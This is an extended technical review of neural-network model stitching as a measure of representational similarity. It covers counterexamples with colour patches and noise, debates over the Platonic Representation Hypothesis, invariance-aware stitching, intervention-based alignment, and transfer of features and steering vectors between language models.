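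The early cuts are especially informative because a plain patch produces nearly the same activations at every image position, apart from the edges, and a 1×1 convolution can't add any spatial pattern. The receiver must therefore be assigning ten different labels to ten nearly uniform inputs, all unlike the activations a handwritten digit would produce. These inputs are an extreme case of the unfamiliar activations that Balogh and Jelasity detected. A detector like theirs would probably flag them, but Smith and colleagues didn't test this.

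An untrained ResNet-18 sender also reached 100% accuracy at every cut on colour patches, as did the greyscale network stitched to itself. To find out why, Smith and colleagues used a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen activations. The probe identified a patch's colour from the activations of an untrained ResNet-18 with 100% accuracy at every depth. For greyscale digits, its accuracy fell from about 98% at the early cuts to 83% at the last.

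Smith and colleagues answer that the untrained senders strengthen their case, because random convolutions keep red patches near other red patches and stitching needs only separate groups. They say the stitch and receiver become "a complex but fixed probe". That description is fair, but it limits what they have refuted, since a probe is working correctly when it finds colour labels in activations that contain them.

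### Random noise with ten labels

The third stage used no sender network. Smith and colleagues drew ten random vectors, one per class, each the same size as the receiver's activations at the cut. They added a little random noise to each vector to make 6,000 training and 1,000 test examples per class. They stitched these fake activations into the Digit receiver with full success.

An affine map can send well-separated class means to almost any targets, which explains the result at the final classifier. The map has less freedom at earlier convolutional cuts, so success there was not guaranteed, and stitching did sometimes fail. Results varied widely when the receiver was a VGG19 trained on Colour or Colour-Only. For the worst of these networks, repeated attempts at an early cut ranged from 40% to 80%.

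Making the clusters wider reduced the accuracy. With an MNIST receiver whose own accuracy was 98%, noise with a radius of 0.5 gave 99.7%, and noise with a radius of 1.0 gave 96.0%. By choosing the radius, an experimenter could make the stitching penalty negative, zero or positive without using a similar network. Smith and colleagues conclude that how well the classes cluster may explain much of the success of stitching between real networks.

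The name "random noise" is slightly misleading because the class vectors effectively encode the label. Under Almudévar and Ortega's definition, which concerns only information about the label, the noise is similar to a good classifier's representation. The experiment refutes the claim that a successful stitch needs common input patterns, but not the claim that it needs label information.

### Labels shifted by one

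In the next test, Smith and colleagues cut a network trained on greyscale MNIST, rejoined the two parts with a stitching layer, and trained that layer with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as "8". This worked well at later cuts but lost some accuracy at early ones. For one network, every nonzero shift they tried gave similar curves. Stitching a Colour-Only network sometimes produced the shifted labels perfectly, even with the cut before the first block.

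They argue that the network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart, yet stitching aligns the two. This is right about the digits, and it shows that accuracy can't confirm that the map sends each class to its natural counterpart. But it isn't an example of stitching wrongly pairing two different networks, because the sender and the receiver are the same network and so share all their cues.

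The losses at the early cuts suggest a useful control that Smith and colleagues don't propose. If a stitch works with the true labels but fails with shifted ones, the map probably relies on more than clusters that can be moved freely. If stitching works equally well with both sets of labels, its success with the true labels is weak evidence of anything beyond the label.

### ImageNet, altered textures and birdsong

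Smith and colleagues then tested ResNet-50 networks on harder data. They present these tests only as supporting evidence, because nobody can be sure which cues a network uses on real photographs.

One pair builds on work by Geirhos and colleagues, who found that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. To push networks towards shape, they made Stylized ImageNet, in which local texture no longer predicts the class. Another pair joins a network trained on ImageNet photographs to one trained to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The text describes the birdsong network as stitched to ImageNet, but the results table has ImageNet as the sender, so the stitched network sorts photographs from ten ImageNet classes using the late layers of a birdsong classifier.

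Each stitching layer learned the sender's task. The figures are top-1 accuracies in percent.

| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Linear | Receiver on its own task | Receiver on the sender's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.39 | 58.61 | 61.53 | 65.31 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 56.18 | 60.18 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.61 | 11.23 | 17.60 | 30.26 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 | 7.15 |
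| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.40 | 19.00 | 25.00 | 46.20 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 | 6.59 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.77 | 4.11 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 | none |

Whether a stitch passes depends on which of the last two columns is the standard. By the higher one, which Smith and colleagues use, ImageNet into Stylized passes from the third block on, birdsong passes only at the linear classifier, and Stylized into ImageNet never passes. By the lower one, every stitch with a figure in that column passes at every cut. The lower standard is close to meaningless, because even a birdsong stitch that gets 15.40% on a ten-class task passes, where guessing would give 10%. The higher standard also has problems. A stitch that scores 88.40% on photographs beats the 77.98% scored on birdsong, but this may only show that the photographs are easier.

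The sender's own accuracy would be a better baseline. Stitching the ImageNet network into the Stylized one gives 74.34% accuracy, just below the 76.13% that the ImageNet network scores alone. Stitching Stylized into ImageNet gives 49.17%, while the Stylized network alone scores 56.18% on its own task. Smith and colleagues attribute this second failure mainly to the weak sender. But Insulla and colleagues' argument about output weights implies that, at the linear cut, some affine map should normally reproduce the sender's answers exactly. The seven-point gap therefore probably comes from the short, untuned training of the stitching layer rather than from a conflict between texture and shape.

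The birdsong stitch passes at only one cut, where all that remains of the birdsong network is a linear classifier. The stitch there is little more than a linear probe on ImageNet features, so it provides almost no evidence about how the two networks process pictures and sounds. At the first four cuts, where the birdsong network still does substantial processing after the stitch, accuracy never reaches 50%.

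Stitching noise into ImageNet is the more surprising success, since it reaches 96.59% accuracy at the third block with 1,000 classes. At the first two blocks it fails, with accuracy below 5%. Smith and colleagues suspect that the short training is the cause, but it could also be the restriction to one map for all positions. They suggest something similar for VGG19, whose early activation grids are much larger than those in their ResNet-18.

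### Autoencoders that turn clothes into digits

Smith and colleagues also tested whether the problem extends beyond classifiers. They stitched an encoder trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes and bags, to a decoder trained on handwritten digits. No digit is the correct output for a coat, so they had to invent targets. In one version, they paired classes, for example bags with 0 and coats with 1, and matched images at random within each pair. In the other, they ignored the classes and paired encoded Fashion-MNIST images with encoded digits one to one, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance.

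Both versions turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits. Replacing the Fashion-MNIST encoder with a CIFAR-10 one also produced recognisable digits. The class version gave blurrier digits, probably because the best output under random pairing is the class average.

Smith and colleagues offer this as a warning about earlier autoencoder experiments. But those experiments used a much stricter test. Yu and colleagues' stitched autoencoders had to reconstruct the particular input image, whereas here any plausible digit counts as a success. A decoder that has only produced digits will tend to produce a digit from any code that lands in a familiar region. The warning applies to judging a stitched autoencoder by whether its output looks realistic, but not to tests that compare the output with the input.

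### How much the counterexamples prove

Each stage has a weakness. The first uses the standard procedure, but information about shape may leak through. The tests with colour patches and noise rule out such leaks but depart from the standard procedure. The larger networks are realistic, but nobody knows for certain which cues they use. Smith and colleagues rely on the stages together, which is enough for their main conclusion. If noise can be stitched into a digit classifier, a successful stitch can't by itself guarantee that two networks use the same input patterns.

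They are also right that failures in other cases don't make the inference sound, because someone who stitches two new networks can't know beforehand whether the pair is one of the misleading ones. They answer the complaint that coloured digits are too simple by arguing that gradient training tends to find simple rules in complicated data as well.

The experiments don't show how common misleading pairs are. Smith and colleagues built their examples to fool the method, so the share that fooled it can't serve as an error rate. Measuring one would require many pairs of ordinarily trained networks whose cues were known independently, and a count of how often same-cue and different-cue pairs stitch. In the coloured-digit tests on ResNet-18, both kinds nearly always stitched, so success there provides almost no evidence about cues. At early cuts in ResNet-50, many different-cue pairs fail, so a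 success would be stronger evidence.

Some of their wording goes further than this. In an earlier workshop paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Smith and Marcu (2024) argued that stitching cannot reflect how far networks capture similar information. The 2025 paper adds that "no meaningful conclusion" follows from whether two networks stitch. That is too strong if information includes label information, because an accurate stitch does show that the networks share it. Their lay summary is better worded, saying that stitching concentrates on what a network decides and can miss how it decides.

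### The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Smith and colleagues aim part of their argument at a much broader claim. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as the shadows of reality. The hypothesis extends Bansal and colleagues' "Anna Karenina" scenario by adding that what successful networks share is a model of the world.

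Their evidence includes stitching, for which they cite Lenc and Vedaldi, Bansal and colleagues, and the relative representations of Moschella and colleagues. They also cite work in which a single linear map from a vision network into a language model was enough to caption images and answer questions about them.

Most of the case rests on something else, the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input, one finds its k nearest neighbours in each network's representation and computes the fraction that the two lists share:

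`score = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours) / k`

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision networks, those that solved more tasks had more similar neighbours. Using captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they then found that better language models agreed more with vision networks. They also point to similarities between networks and brains.

There is a theoretical argument too. Some contrastive networks, which learn by telling pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs, end up with a similarity between observations a and b of roughly

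`log( P(a and b together) / (P(a) · P(b)) ) + constant`

If two things occur together three times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 3 plus the constant. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images and sentences, so a vision network and a language network should arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues say the mathematics holds strictly only in the idealised case.

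Smith and colleagues "strongly disagree" that a shared model of reality could explain why their stitches work. It's hard to see what reality an ImageNet network has in common with clusters of random numbers, and well-separated classes explain the result more simply. Smith and colleagues do acknowledge that Huh and colleagues rely mainly on structural scores and use stitching only as support.

So the experiments remove one piece of support for the hypothesis but don't refute it. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that do well at many tasks, and say that special-purpose systems may use shortcuts instead. A network that only has to name ten background colours is an extreme example of a special-purpose system. Huh and colleagues also admit that the agreement between vision and language networks reaches only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and leave open whether that is a lot.

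Huh and colleagues expect a preference for simple solutions to push large networks towards the same solution, while Smith and colleagues cite it as the reason networks learn shortcuts. Both could be right, since large networks might all learn the same shortcut. Agreement alone would then be poor evidence that the networks represent reality accurately.

### Evidence from 2026 on convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) have since questioned the structural scores themselves. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that CKA rises with a network's width even for unrelated representations, if the number of inputs stays the same. Depth also inflates scores when researchers compare all pairs of layers and report the best score, because deeper networks have more pairs that could match by chance.

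Their correction shuffles the inputs of one network, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and recomputes the score 200 times. The threshold is the value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

`max(0, (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold))`

An observed CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 is rescaled to 0.17. If the reported score is the highest over all layers, they also take the highest over all layers after each shuffle.

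They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using 1,024 images and captions. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They regard it as a weaker version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, not a refutation.

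Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours agree in detail. With 1,024 captioned images, a picture's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the set, and some may be included only because nothing closer is available. Two networks can then agree just by grouping cars with cars. When the set grew to 15 million images, the agreement score for a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of the same kind, such as two vision networks, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on large sets. When the number of neighbours compared grew along with the set, the vision–language score was stable, so the broad categories do match.

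A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the score expected by chance with ten neighbours among 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that such an excess shows partial agreement, whereas identical representations would agree at every scale. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent models no longer follow the upward trend reported by Huh and colleagues on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to plain language modelling.

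Their second line of evidence is less clear. They compared how the networks rank the distances between ImageNet images, and concluded that vision and language networks agree on classes but arrange the images within a class differently. Yet within classes, the agreement between vision and language networks was 77–85% of the agreement between vision networks. For class averages, the two figures were 0.79 and 0.94, a ratio of about 84%. By this measure, vision and language networks match nearly as well within classes as between them, so the results on larger image sets are better evidence for the conclusion.

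This matters for stitching because most stitched pairs are two vision networks, and neighbour scores hold up fairly well for those pairs. Class clusters can also explain a successful late stitch more easily than they can explain agreement on fine neighbourhoods. But such agreement doesn't identify the cues, because two networks could place the same pictures close together for different reasons. Smith and colleagues cite Dujmović and colleagues, who earlier made this criticism of a structural score based on distances.

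*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a higher CKA between language models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). It concludes that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture, and that the hypothesis holds for how models take in text but not for how they reason about it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection close to that of Smith and colleagues. It argues that without a criterion for what determines a representation's content, researchers can mistake a shared correlation for shared knowledge of the world.

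### How later work uses the critique

The critique has changed what some researchers claim for stitching, but the method remains in use. Athanasiadis and colleagues start from the critique and attribute the false positives to the fact that stitching doesn't account for invariances, which they try to fix. Koepke and colleagues cite the critique for the point that networks can behave compatibly without sharing internal structure. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, describe stitching as a way to evaluate compatibility. They train a network to predict how similar the layers of two other networks are, given those networks' weights, and use the predictions to choose which layers to try stitching together. The networks don't need to use the same cues for this purpose, because someone reusing a part needs it to work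 and may not care which cues it relies on.

*What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) also makes a modest claim about stitching. It stitches two networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, and treats the result as a test of what one downstream computation can extract. In one direction, the stitched network's performance hardly changed with depth while CKA rose from 0.76 to 0.93, which is a good reason not to treat the two measures as interchangeable. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) still calls stitching a rigorous test of functional interchangeability and lists it among the ways to quantify convergence. That description of what stitching tests is defensible, but Smith and colleagues' noise can also be interchangeable with a trained network's early layers.

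## Stricter tests through invariances and interventions

Accuracy alone cannot show which cues two networks rely on, so researchers have looked for stricter tests. They change the input in ways that leave the sender's representation the same, or they alter activations inside one network and check whether another network's behaviour changes as predicted.

### Training the stitching layer on substitute images

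Athanasiadis and colleagues propose invariance-aware stitching, which is designed to reveal what the sender's representation leaves out. It works as follows.

1. Record the sender's activations at the cut for a real training image x.
2. Start from random noise x′ and adjust its pixels over 200 steps until the sender represents it almost exactly as it represents x.
3. Do this for every training image. The results are called identically represented inputs, an idea that comes from earlier work by Nanda and colleagues.
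4. Train the stitching layer on these substitutes, so that the stitched network treats each one as the intact receiver does.
5. Test the stitched network on real images and compare its outputs with the intact receiver's.

The quantity that step 2 minimises is

`‖sender_early(x′) − sender_early(x)‖ / ‖sender_early(x)‖`

Suppose every real photograph shows either a robin, with colour 1 and shape 1, or a blackbird, with colour −1 and shape −1. The sender's representation is the colour alone. The receiver outputs the shape, and a positive output means "robin". With ordinary training, a stitching layer that passes on the colour unchanged reproduces the receiver's output on every photograph.

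We now replace the photographs with substitutes. The optimisation sets the colour and leaves the shape as it was in the noise. We can assume the shape is 1 or −1 equally often.

| Real photograph (colour, shape) | Sender's representation | Substitutes (colour, shape) | Receiver's output on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 and −1 |
| Blackbird (−1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 and −1 |

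The stitching layer receives the same input with opposite targets. The output that minimises squared error is therefore 0 for both species, so the stitched network does no better than chance on real photographs. If the receiver had relied on colour, its outputs on the substitutes would have been 1 for robins and −1 for blackbirds, and the stitch would still have worked.

A more flexible stitching layer would not help the mismatched pair, because no function gives two different outputs for one input. This removes the main source of false positives in late stitches, which is the layer's freedom to rearrange class clusters. In practice, substitutes match only approximately, so a very flexible layer might exploit the small remaining differences, but what it learned would also have to work on real images.

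The targets must come from the receiver, because under task-loss matching a robin's substitutes keep the label "robin". The stitching layer would then learn to pass on the colour, and the stitch would succeed. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore apply the method to soft-label matching, direct matching and functional latent alignment, and use task-loss matching as a control.

Their agreement score compares class probabilities, so it also registers a partial loss. Suppose the receiver outputs the average of colour and shape. The stitching layer then learns to halve the colour, and a real robin gets 0.5 instead of 1. The answer is still "robin", although half of the receiver's evidence is missing. With g as the intact receiver's class probabilities and h as the stitched network's, the agreement on one image is

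`(g · h) / max(g · g, h · h)`

If g is (0.9, 0.1) and h is (0.6, 0.4), both networks answer "robin", but the agreement is only 0.58/0.82, or 71%.

Passing this test shows that the sender has kept what the receiver needs, but not that the sender's own answers depend on the same cue. If the sender's representation kept both colour and shape, each substitute would be a copy of the original bird, and the stitch would succeed even if the sender's late layers used only colour. The test therefore concerns only invariances, and only in one direction. To find out whether the receiver ignores something that the sender keeps, we would need to stitch the other way round.

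### Four senders of increasing difference

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same ResNet-18, which they had trained on CIFAR-10:

- the receiver itself;
- a network with the same training but a different random start;
- a self-supervised network trained with SimCLR;
- a network trained on CIFAR-10 images with added coloured pixels that indicated the class.

The last sender had learned the shortcut. It did only slightly better than chance on images without the added pixels, while ordinary networks did about equally well with and without them. The stitching experiment for this sender used images with the pixels so that both networks had the cue they relied on.

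Without substitutes, every objective gave high agreement at deep cuts, even for the shortcut-trained sender. Smith and colleagues had found this problem with task-loss matching, and it also affects soft-label and direct matching. Direct matching was often stricter at earlier cuts. In the two vision transformers that Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested, direct matching gave the shortcut-trained sender high agreement only at the last layer. This fits the class-cluster argument, which applies most strongly just before the classifier.

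With substitutes, agreement for the shortcut-trained sender quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. Across the four senders, agreement fell more sharply the more different the sender was, as expected. Direct matching gave lower agreement than the other two objectives throughout.

The substitutes might simply be bad images. Task-loss matching addresses this, because it should be unaffected if the sender represents the substitutes like the originals. It gave much the same results as ordinary stitching. In another check, Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a network to itself, giving one half the real images and the other half the substitutes, and direct matching was close to perfect. In a simpler check, soft-label matching did not recover the obvious solution for stitching ViT-Base, a larger vision transformer, to itself. Its low scores on that network are therefore weak evidence of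 a difference.

These checks show that the substitutes work for the sender, but not that the receiver's response to them is informative. An image optimised from noise may not look like anything recognisable, and two networks that use the same cues on real photographs may respond to it differently. This could partly explain the faster fall for a sender that differs only in its random start. A low score therefore shows a difference in invariances, which may or may not matter on ordinary images.

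### Shortcuts that neither network had learned

A stitching layer can also exploit a cue that neither network has used. To test for this, Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into the CIFAR-10 receiver, using CIFAR-10 images with coloured pixels that indicated the class. Neither network had seen these pixels in training, so only the stitching layer could have learned to use them.

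They measured agreement on test images whose pixels indicated the correct class and subtracted the agreement on images whose pixels indicated other classes. A difference of zero means that the stitched network does not use these pixels. With ordinary training, the stitched network used them under every objective, and most when each class's pixels had a fixed position. The effect disappeared when random noise replaced the informative pixels.

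Training on substitutes greatly reduced the effect, often to nearly zero, probably because the receiver's output on a substitute depends on the picture and hardly at all on the added pixels, so the pixels no longer reliably predict the target. But soft-label matching still used the shortcut somewhat in the transformers. In the small transformer, ViT-Tiny, direct matching removed the effect much better than functional latent alignment did. No objective was best everywhere, and the objectives that found more similarity tended to exploit unseen cues more.

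Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for functional similarity, so they judge the method by whether its results match intuition. The shortcut-trained sender is the best of these cases, because its reliance on the pixels is independently known. There is no such independent check on how similar a self-supervised and a supervised network should be. Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested only image classifiers.

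### A changed conclusion about robust networks

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give the wrong answer. Adversarial training includes such images in the training data, which makes a network more robust to them. In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity reported that robust and non-robust networks were functionally similar. They had used task-loss matching, so Athanasiadis and colleagues revisited the question.

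They trained two ordinary and two robust networks on CIFAR-10, from different random starts, and stitched the possible combinations. Half of the robust networks' training examples were adversarial, with each pixel value changed by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. They used separate stitching layers and tests for clean and adversarial images, because a network might handle them differently.

Under ordinary stitching, both direct matching and functional latent alignment again suggested that robust and non-robust networks were compatible on both kinds of image. Soft-label matching failed when the receiver was non-robust and the images were adversarial. So replacing task-loss matching with a stricter objective did not by itself overturn the 2023 conclusion.

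Using substitute images made robust and non-robust networks look much less similar, even on clean images. Pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other combination, a pattern that largely did not show up with ordinary stitching. VGG-16, the vision transformers and a larger ImageNet task gave similar results.

The two conclusions are compatible if they refer to different kinds of shared information. The 2023 experiments suggest that a non-robust network's early layers can provide what a robust receiver needs to classify ordinary images. But the two networks may be invariant to different changes in an image. Athanasiadis and colleagues cite earlier findings that non-robust networks have idiosyncratic invariances and that adversarial training reduces them. This would also explain why two non-robust networks with the same training agree less than two robust ones. It is therefore better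 to say that robust and non-robust networks share usable label information but differ in their invariances than to call them "similar" or "different".

### Swapping a number between two networks

Changing the input shows what a representation preserves, but not which parts the later layers use. An intervention tests this by changing some activations directly. Suppose one network has counted seven objects and another has counted three. If we copy the activations that represent "seven" from the first into the second, the second should continue as if it had counted seven.

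Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, turns this into a method for comparing networks. Each network A or B gets its own trained rotation, Q_A or Q_B, which may also rescale the activations uniformly. The rotation puts the part that affects behaviour into the first k coordinates and everything else into the rest. To transfer information from A to B, the method combines the first k coordinates from A with the remaining ones from B, then undoes B's rotation:

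`new h_B = Q_B⁻¹ (first k of Q_A h_A, rest of Q_B h_B)`

Here h_A and h_B are the activations of the two networks. Training keeps both networks' weights frozen and adjusts the rotations until the altered network behaves as predicted. The score is the proportion of new interventions that produce the predicted behaviour. Grant trains on transfers in both directions and on transfers between two runs of the same network, and reports the score for the direction with the lowest score.

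The transfers within one network help exclude information that is present but unused. Suppose A stores its count twice, as (7, 7), and its later layers read only the first number. A stitching layer could take the second number and still give B the right count. In Model Alignment Search, copying only the second number into a run of A where the count is 3 gives (3, 7), and A still behaves as if it had counted 3. The transfer should have made A behave as if it had counted 7, so training favours the first number.

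Grant tested this on small recurrent networks (GRUs) that read a series of up to 20 objects and then had to produce the same number of response tokens. Ordinary stitching was nearly perfect even with a map of rank 2, which can pass on only two dimensions of the activations. Model Alignment Search could compress the behaviour into as few as four dimensions. Stitching is easier because it replaces the receiver's whole activation vector and needs only one vector that works for each behaviour, whereas an intervention also has to work with whatever remains of the receiver's own activations.

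The method aligned separately trained GRUs well but gave a low score between GRUs and small transformers at the hidden layer, although CKA was fairly high there. Grant attributes this to a known difference in how they count. A GRU carries a running total from step to step, whereas these transformers recount the earlier objects at each step, so changing the activations at one step has a lasting effect in the GRU that it doesn't have in the transformer. The low score is good evidence that the networks use the number differently in later computation, but not that the transformer doesn't represent the number.

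GRUs trained on different number tasks also aligned poorly. One task required the count modulo 4, so seven objects called for three responses, and another required the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Interventions using a single number variable worked well within each kind of network, but transfers between the two kinds were worse. Grant concludes that the networks encode numbers differently. For the modulo task, though, the information might be missing rather than encoded differently. A network could solve that task by keeping only the remainder, and no map could then recover whether the count had been three or seven.

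Grant also fine-tuned small DeepSeek language models (1.5 billion parameters) on either toxic or non-toxic text. Toxic models aligned better with other toxic models than with non-toxic ones, but non-toxic models aligned no better with each other than with toxic ones. Grant suggests comparing new models with known toxic ones to detect misalignment. The experiment is a small proof of principle, with three fine-tuning runs of each kind. The score measures how well one model predicts the tokens another generated, so similar writing styles could account for some of the difference.

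A false positive is harder to produce here than in ordinary stitching, because a rotation cannot stretch a faint direction relative to the others, and one rotation per network has to work for transfers in both directions. But training still searches for directions that produce the desired behaviour, so an intervention can succeed by activating a normally dormant direction that happens to influence the output. Grant acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to remove all irrelevant activity. Keeping k small reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

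A variant of the method is meant for comparisons with brains, where researchers can usually record activity but not alter it. It trains the altered activations to resemble recorded ones that should lead to the predicted behaviour. When Grant simulated this by making one of two GRUs read-only during training, the variant transferred the count into the read-only network better than either form of stitching. Confirming such a result in a real brain would still require stimulating it.

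### Carrying features between language models

Another way to limit false positives is to train the map for one purpose and test it on another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with pairs of language models from the same family, one smaller and one larger. They trained affine maps in both directions between the models' residual streams. A residual stream is the vector at each token to which every layer of a transformer adds its results. They trained each map to reproduce the other model's activations on ordinary web text, with an extra penalty when the two maps failed to undo each other.

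They first ran the early layers of one model and the late layers of the other. The table gives the loss for predicting the next token, so lower is better.

| Model pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller → larger | Larger → smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

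Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original performance and limited by the weaker model. This description fits GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium, but the other five combinations did worse than either model alone. Stitching Gemma 2B into 9B gave a loss of 3.28 instead of 2.36, which means the geometric average probability of the correct token was about 2.5 times lower.

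Mapping the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. This is weak evidence of what the models share, because a larger space can hold a lossless copy of the smaller one regardless of what the larger model has learned.

The researchers then transferred interpretable parts of the models. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation vector into a few active features, chosen from thousands, each with its own direction. The affine maps can translate these directions into the other model. Without further training, the transferred autoencoders left much more of the variance unexplained than the originals had in their own models: 52% instead of 17% for Pythia, 39% instead of 11% for GPT-2, and 42% instead of 21% for Gemma. But with further training, the transferred Pythia autoencoder reached about 90% explained variance using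 30–50% less computation than training from scratch.

In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas features related to meaning tended to transfer either very well or poorly. Chen and colleagues used a language model to rewrite sentences with different content but the same structure, and called a feature structural if it was active in all the versions. In both GPT-2 models, one structural feature reduced a particular attention head's focus on the start of the text. But after transfer to the larger model, it also increased the same kind of attention in another head, so a feature can keep a recognisable role and still have new effects.

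On most of the eight classification datasets, probes trained on Pythia 70M worked on Pythia 160M without retraining. The exceptions were the datasets about programming code and human languages, where retraining the probes nearly restored normal performance. The results without retraining are better evidence that the map preserves the meaning of directions, because a retrained probe can adapt to a different arrangement.

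### Steering one model with another model's vector

Chen and colleagues' strongest test of later use was steering, which adjusts a model's activations along a chosen direction to change what it writes. They subtracted one Gemma model's average activations on English text from its average activations on text in another language, then used the resulting vector to make the model answer English prompts in that language. They also translated the vector into the other Gemma model. The direction came entirely from the first model, but they set the strength of the intervention using text run through the second.

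The table shows the percentage of 163 answers in the intended language. Without steering, the figure was 0% or 1% for every language.

| Language | 9B with its own vector | 9B with 2B's vector | 2B with its own vector | 2B with 9B's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
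| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Average of all 20 languages | 32 | 22 | 54 | 29 |

The German result is hard to explain as a false positive. The map was not trained on steering or language labels, yet a direction from one model had almost the same effect in the other as that model's own direction. Both models must use that direction similarly in later computation, at least when choosing the language.

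The average for the 9B model overstates how well transfer worked. In French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the model's own vectors mostly failed while the transferred ones worked in more than half of the answers, so the own-vector results are a poor upper limit for transfer in those languages. In Czech, Greek and Swedish, where the model's own vectors worked, transfer ranged from complete failure to moderate success.

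Failures were more common in languages that were rarer in web text. The affine map had little chance to learn the directions for those languages, so a failure could reflect its training rather than a difference between the models. Steering towards other instructions, such as a required answer format, also transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the map's training text lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Some instructions also had only about ten example pairs, which makes both the vectors and the measured success rates noisy.

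All the pairs came from the same family and used the same tokenizer, so similar steering results may be less likely between models with different designs and training data.

### Agreement, decodability and use

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, connected two language models, the transformer Pythia and the recurrent model RWKV. Both have about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and they share a tokenizer. A trained adapter encodes each model's activations into a common space and decodes them for either model. The researchers measured separately how well the two encodings agree and how well the adapter recovers one model's activations from the other's.

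The encodings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.901 on new text. Decoding recovered 56% of the variance in Pythia's activations from RWKV's and 59% in the opposite direction. Agreement can be higher than recovery because an encoder can discard whatever the two models do not share. If each encoder kept only one common feature, the encodings could agree perfectly while most of the activations remained unrecoverable. Part of the shortfall comes from the adapter itself, which recovered only about 70% of the variance when it encoded and decoded either model's own activations.

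The correlation was 0.965 before the researchers subtracted the average encoding, but it was inflated by a component that was the same for every token and made up 65% of the encodings' squared length. Pairing the tokens at random reduced the corrected correlation to zero and made decoding worse than always predicting the average. The match therefore depends on the particular tokens, but it may not depend on their meaning. Both models receive the same tokens in the same positions, and Kotama and colleagues did not separate the effect of meaning from the effects of vocabulary, position or syntax.

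The adapter is also flexible enough that it could produce a false positive. It uses about 134 million parameters in each direction, roughly eight times as many as an affine map. Kotama and colleagues reply that an affine map alone recovered 49% and 54% of the variance at five representative layers, about nine-tenths of what the adapter achieved, so most of the decodability does not need the adapter's extra capacity. But when tested on their own training data, linear maps also predicted almost any layer of one model from almost any layer of the other, and did only slightly better for layers at the same depth. Decodability is therefore weak evidence that two particular layers do the same job.

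With RWKV as the sender, the adapter recovered between 55% and 58% of the variance in Pythia's activations at four different cuts, but accuracy on school science questions fell from 59.6% at the earliest cut to 47.0% at the latest. RWKV alone scored 61.8% and Pythia 65.3%, and guessing would give about 25%. Accuracy also fell, from 62.8% to 52.2%, when the adapter merely encoded and decoded RWKV's own activations, so errors of a similar size seem to do more damage at later cuts. The decline therefore does not have to mean that the models diverge with depth.

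The damage was much greater outside the adapter's training domain. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. On Wikipedia text, perplexity at the earliest cut was 94 with RWKV as the sender and 45 with Pythia as the sender, compared with 11 for RWKV alone and 16 for Pythia alone. For Pythia into RWKV, an affine map fitted to Wikipedia text reduced perplexity from 45 to 22, which suggests that the adapter, trained only on instructions and answers, caused part of the problem.

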